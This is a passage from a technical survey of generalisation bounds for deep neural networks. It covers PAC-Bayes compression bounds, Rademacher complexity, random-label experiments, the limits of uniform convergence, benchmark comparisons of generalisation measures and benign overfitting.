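Lotfi and colleagues argue that the bounds in the last column explain less, although they look much better. To get these values, they train a network on part of the data, centre the prior on it, and compute the bound on the rest. If the second stage barely changes the network, KL is close to zero and the bound is little more than the error on held-out images. For a network with ten million weights and 25,000 held-out images, their formula adds only 0.025 to the held-out error. The CIFAR-10 bound of 16.6% therefore certifies that the network performs well but doesn't explain how the first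 stage found it.

With a prior fixed in advance, the bound covers all of the training, but its ImageNet value of 93.5% is only slightly below the error rate of random guessing. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) had estimated that compressing a network to 30 kilobytes would give a sharp bound if the network still classified 90% of the training images correctly. Lotfi and colleagues reached 46.3 kilobytes. At that size the square-root term in the bound is about 0.32, which implies that the compressed network misclassifies around 60% of the training images.

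Zhang and Louis (2025) make a similar criticism in *Position*, a paper on the fragility of generalisation measures. They found that the compressed network's training error was large and rose towards its test error as n increased, while KL stayed almost constant. In their view, the bound mainly measures the quality of the compression. The almost constant KL is less surprising if the number of trained values is the same at every n, because this number largely determines the code length. Lotfi and colleagues instead choose this number to minimise the bound.

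Ebtekar and colleagues list two follow-up papers from 2024 among the positive evidence. Both extend compression bounds to large language models. One treats whole documents as the independent examples, and the other allows for dependence between tokens.

There is also a claim of non-vacuous bounds from Rademacher complexity itself. Truong (2022), in *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning*, reports them for convolutional networks that sort MNIST images into a small number of classes. The complexity bound is

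c · √((d + 1)/n) · (a product over layers),

where d is the number of inputs and c is 1 or 2, depending on the activation. Truong describes the bound as independent of depth, but only the explicit factor of L is missing. For a fully connected ReLU layer, the product contains the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit.

Even if that product is 1, the complexity bound for ReLU is 0.23 with 784 inputs and 60,000 images. Converting class scores into margins multiplies it by twice the number of classes. At a margin of 1, this gives 0.9 for two classes and 4.6 for ten, which is why the claim covers only a few classes. The bound by Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis from the section on depth uses the same norm but replaces √(d + 1) with √(2(L + log d)). With 784 inputs, this bound is smaller for networks of up to about 385 layers.

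### True and random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on data with random labels without changing the architecture, the optimiser or its settings. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. Without data augmentation or weight decay, its test accuracy was 85.75% with true labels and 9.78% with random ones, so the gap between training and test accuracy rose from 14 to 90 percentage points. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

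A bound for one fixed function class cannot explain why generalisation differs between true and random labels. The empirical Rademacher complexity Rad_S(F) depends on the inputs and the random signs but not on the labels, so the contraction inequality gives the same bound in both cases. That bound must be at least 0.90 to hold for random labels, which makes it useless for the true labels.

Weight penalties can shrink the function class, but they did not change the overall result. With weight decay, AlexNet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10, but Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted them. Training Inception on the true labels without weight decay or data augmentation lowered its test accuracy by only about three percentage points.

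*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses these experiments to argue against the idea that training implicitly restricts the network to a simple class. If it did, the gap would be small for random labels too, so the network would have to make many errors on the training set. This reasoning rules out a single simple class for all data, but training might still reach different classes under different labels.

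A measured eigenvalue count can depend on the labels, because it describes the trained weights. A linear classifier on k fixed features can fit n random two-class labels only if k is at least about n/2, or 25,000 for CIFAR-10. With true labels, a few dozen features may be enough. However, a network can adapt its features to random labels. Its last hidden layer could map the training images to ten tight clusters with either set of labels, leaving about ten large eigenvalues, and any difference in the count would have to appear in earlier layers. The published VGG-19 counts are for true labels only, so they do not test whether the count depends on the labels.

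Compression bounds distinguish true labels from random ones. Describing a network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. The KL term is then about n log 10, so the square root in the PAC-Bayes bound exceeds 1. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels, their error bound was 100% at every level of compression. When they shuffled the pixels instead, convolutional networks lost their advantage over fully connected ones in both the bound and accuracy.

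### Norms that grow with the sample size

A useful bound should also shrink as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this on MNIST with five-layer fully connected networks 1,024 units wide. They updated the weights after every example and stopped when the network classified 99% of the training images with a margin of at least 10.

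As the number of training examples n increased, the test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the distance between the weights and their starting values grew at least as fast as n^(0.4). The product of the layers' largest singular values grew roughly in proportion to n. As a result, the bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and the related bound by Neyshabur and colleagues increased at least as fast as n^(0.68). With ten times as much data, the test error fell to 37% of its previous value while the bounds became almost five times as large.

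Nagarajan and Kolter report that this problem is less severe with larger batches. Bounds based on parameter counts avoid it because the count does not depend on n. A bound that uses both eigenvalue counts and weight norms could still have the problem because of its norms.

### A limit on uniform bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter then ask whether a better choice of class could solve the problem. They construct a linear classifier that generalises well even though every two-sided uniform bound for it is vacuous. Such a bound limits |R(f) − R̂(f)| for all functions in a class at once.

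Each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is random noise in D dimensions, with average squared length 32. The weights start at zero, and one gradient step sets them to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the first part contributes 4y to the output on any input. The noise in a new input is almost perpendicular to the noise in every training input, so it contributes about ±1. The classifier is therefore wrong on about one new input in 25,000. The noise part of the weights contains each training input's own noise, which adds about 32y to the output on that input.

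Reversing the noise in every training input, without changing its first part or its label, changes the output to 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed sample has the same distribution as the original, so the class cannot in general exclude the classifier that would have been learned from the reversed sample. For almost every sample, the class therefore contains a function with a very small expected error and a training error of 1.

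Nagarajan and Kolter's argument also affects local Rademacher complexity. Given random signs σᵢ, if we reverse the noise only in the examples with σᵢ = +1, the classifier learned from this modified sample misclassifies exactly those examples in the original sample. Its losses therefore have a correlation of about ½ with the signs. Its expected error ε is still tiny, so its loss has an L2 norm of √ε and stays in the localised class at any radius above √ε. The local complexity is then about ½ even at a very small radius, so the squared critical radius r*² must be about ½ or more. Nagarajan and Kolter do not discuss local bounds by name, but their definition uses only functions that the algorithm learns, all of which have small expected error.

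The argument therefore applies to any local bound whose class contains the networks learned from most samples. In the example, it also applies to the method of Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura, which transfers a bound from a compressed network to the original. Setting the noise weights to zero gives a simple classifier with a small bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter point out that this bound cannot be extended to the original classifier here. They show that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same limitation.

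The eigenvalues also correctly indicate that the spectral bound will be large, even though the classifier generalises. The noise has a million equal eigenvalues of 0.000032, while the useful direction has one of 0.004. At a scale of one thousandth of the trace, there are about 999 effective degrees of freedom, almost one per training example, and the useful direction contributes only 0.11 of them.

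The result does not apply to one-sided bounds, which control R(f) − R̂(f) but not R̂(f) − R(f), although Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make existing tools one-sided. The example has far more weights than training examples, so it does not affect Suzuki's excess-risk theorem when the network is narrow enough for P/n to be small. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that uniform bounds may still work for gradient descent with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

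The example also changes with n, because u gets shorter and D has to increase as n grows, so it does not describe the effect of adding data to one fixed problem. Nagarajan and Kolter partly address this with a ReLU network of 100,000 hidden units trained to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. As n rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. However, the network misclassified the whole training set after they moved each point to the other sphere and switched its label. This evidence is experimental, and the data are still artificial.

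The result does not contradict the classical theorem that a class is learnable only if its training losses converge uniformly to their expected losses. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability must hold for every distribution, whereas the puzzle about deep networks concerns a particular algorithm on particular data.

### Large-scale comparisons

A measure that is too large to give a useful bound could still rank networks correctly by generalisation error. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well more than 40 measures do this. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to about the same training loss, using every combination of three values for each of seven settings, including width, depth, batch size and learning rate.

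They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. A perfect measure scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. The last two columns compare networks that differ only in depth or only in width.

| Measure | All networks | Depth only | Width only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.91 | −0.17 |
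| Bound based on largest singular values | −0.54 | −0.91 | −0.24 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.26 | 0.53 | −0.17 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.29 | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.27 |

The path norm combines the products of weights along every path from input to output. Sharpness is high if a small change to the weights can noticeably increase the training error. Sharpness performed best among these measures, ordering about 74% of pairs correctly. The singular-value bound ordered only 23% correctly, which is worse than chance. Counting weights also did worse than chance, because deeper and wider networks tended to have smaller generalisation gaps.

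*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) judged each measure by its worst result across many experimental settings, because an average can hide settings in which a measure fails completely. It compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments with the image datasets CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Every measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation error.

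They found that most of the measures reliably predicted the effect of changing the sample size n, which Jiang and colleagues had not varied. The growth with n that Nagarajan and Kolter observed is therefore not universal. All of the measures were less reliable for changes in width and depth. Norm-based measures did best when only the learning rate changed.

Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to show why a norm can predict generalisation without causing it. Among classifiers that separate the training examples with a fixed margin, a smaller weight norm means the boundary lies further from the data, which gives a smaller error bound. But multiplying the final weights by ten changes the norm without changing any prediction. They conclude that a norm-based bound may be useful for comparing networks trained in the usual way, but not after someone changes the norm directly.

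Zhang and Louis show how easily training settings can change a norm. They trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST with different numbers of examples, n. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell as n increased. With Adam at the same learning rate, it stayed near 0.1 and moved up and down. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error was similar in all three cases.

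One could reply that a measure should change with the optimiser, since different optimisers can find different functions. Zhang and Louis accept this but object to a measure changing greatly when the test error and predictions barely change. They prove that when a network's outputs do not depend on the scale of its weights, two training schedules can produce identical functions with very different weight norms.

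Neither of the two large comparisons includes effective degrees of freedom. If the threshold is set as a fraction of the trace, the number of effective degrees of freedom would pass this test of scale, but the full spectral bounds might not, because they also contain weight norms. Lotfi and colleagues' compression bounds are not reliable across network sizes either. They predict better generalisation for networks with fewer parameters, although larger networks tend to generalise better.

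### Fitting noisy labels exactly

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, but their test error rose steadily with the proportion of random labels. The networks had therefore learned from the correct labels while memorising the incorrect ones. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler (2020) analysed a simpler form of this behaviour in *Benign overfitting in linear regression*. Overfitting is benign if a model fits noisy labels exactly and still has a small excess risk.

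The effective ranks r_k and R_k from the section on eigenvalues describe when this can happen. In the earlier example with ten eigenvalues of 0.09, a million eigenvalues of 10⁻⁷, n = 10,000 and noise variance 0.25, fitting the noise added only about 0.003 to the excess risk. The increase was small because, in the million directions with small eigenvalues, each training or new input has a component of squared length about 0.1 that is almost perpendicular to the components of all the other inputs.

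But the weights needed to fit the noise are large. Their squared length is about 10,000 × 0.25/0.1 = 25,000, so a class that contains them needs a norm limit B of about 158. The global Rademacher bound is then B√(Σⱼ μⱼ/n) = 1.58.

Localisation hardly helps. The part of the function that fits the noise has an L2 norm of only about 0.05 on new inputs. But scaling the small eigenvalues by B² makes them 0.0025, so at radius r = 0.05 each of the million directions still contributes 0.0025. The bound on the local complexity is

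φ(0.05) = √((2/10,000) × 2,500) ≈ 0.71.

The squared critical radius is also about 0.71, more than 200 times the actual noise error. A function that is nearly zero on new inputs can match any pattern of noise on the training inputs, and a uniform bound has to cover all such functions. Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier works in much the same way. Both examples depend on a very long tail of small eigenvalues, the opposite of the rapid decay that gives a small r*².

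This calculation cannot explain benign overfitting through the activations of a hidden layer narrower than the training set. It requires r_k to be much larger than n, but r_k cannot exceed the number of remaining eigenvalues, which is at most the number of units in the layer. The widest layer in the VGG-19 measurements has 4,096 units, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The neural tangent kernel has one feature for every weight, so its spectrum could have a long enough tail. For deep networks, the mechanism would therefore have to appear in the tangent kernel or in the way the features adapt to the labels.

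### High-rank networks that generalise

The compression theorem of Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura assumes that the singular values of the weight matrices decay. Networks can also generalise well without this property. Hashimoto, Sonoda and colleagues (2025), in *Why High-rank Neural Networks Generalize?*, cite experiments from 2020 in which networks with high-rank weights and large singular values performed well. They derive a Rademacher bound that becomes smaller as the singular values grow. For square, invertible weight matrices, it has the form

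constant × Π_l (activation factor of layer l)/(√n · Π_l |det W_l|^(1/2)).

The determinant's absolute value is the product of the singular values. It appears in the denominator because replacing h(x) with h(Wx) squeezes the function into a region |det W| times smaller, which reduces its L2 norm over the whole input space.

The other factors can cancel this improvement. Leaky ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope a. For a layer of width m, the paper bounds the activation factor by a^(−m/2), which is 10²⁵⁰ for a = 0.1 and m = 500. Doubling every singular value from 1 to 2 reduces the bound by only a factor of about 10⁷⁵ per layer. Hashimoto and colleagues also note that larger determinants can increase the factor for the final part of the network.

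The experiments use the bound to guide training. In a regression problem with three inputs and 1,000 examples, adding a penalty proportional to the bound reduced both the bound and the generalisation gap. Since the penalty directly lowers the bound, this is weak evidence that the bound explains the gap. A related penalty improved the test accuracy of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. The theory doesn't cover networks with exact ReLU activations.

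High-rank weights do not rule out a small number of effective degrees of freedom. A rotation matrix has full rank but leaves the covariance eigenvalues of its input unchanged, so if they decay rapidly before the rotation, they still do afterwards. Hashimoto and colleagues' work therefore challenges the assumption about α, the decay exponent of the weights, more than the assumption about β, the decay exponent of the activations. The evidence for the β assumption is also mixed, because VGG-19 generalised well even though its estimated β was close to 1 in the early and middle layers.

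### Whether any such measure can be enough

Zhang and Louis cite a 2023 result by Gastpar and colleagues that bounds cannot be uniformly tight for overparameterised models, which casts doubt on the whole approach. A measure could still be accurate for particular algorithms and data, but it would have to take both into account.

Zhang and Louis suggest measuring functions instead of weights. Their preferred PAC-Bayes bound uses the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training set. It is non-vacuous on their two-class tasks, increases with the proportion of random labels, and ranks MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty. A standard PAC-Bayes measure based on the trained weights gives almost the same values for all three data sets. However, they calculate the probability using a Gaussian process, an approximation for very wide networks, so the bound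 cannot reflect feature learning or the choice of optimiser.

Another option is to measure how much the learned function depends on the training sample. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that this can give guarantees for a specific algorithm and data distribution even when the whole class is too complex for a uniform bound. But they also construct a problem where most existing bounds of this kind fail and traditional bounds succeed.

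Ebtekar and colleagues make the more basic objection that a small class can guarantee that training and expected loss are close, but not that either is low. In their example with arithmetic modulo 19, three observations leave 19¹⁶ possible functions, and equally many of them take each of the 19 possible values at any new point. No algorithm can therefore predict that value better than chance without favouring some functions in advance. Learning from earlier problems does not remove this difficulty, because generalising from them to a new problem also requires a preference.

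They propose favouring functions with short programs, where a program may use any information already available. They prove that another method can predict better only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. This ideal method is uncomputable, so it gives no practical bound for a given network.

The objection does not invalidate a bound on the generalisation gap, because such a bound does not limit the training loss. It applies more strongly to excess-risk bounds, which need an assumption about the true function f₀. Suzuki's theorem bounds the excess risk if f₀ has a particular layered structure, but it does not explain why real images or text should have that structure.
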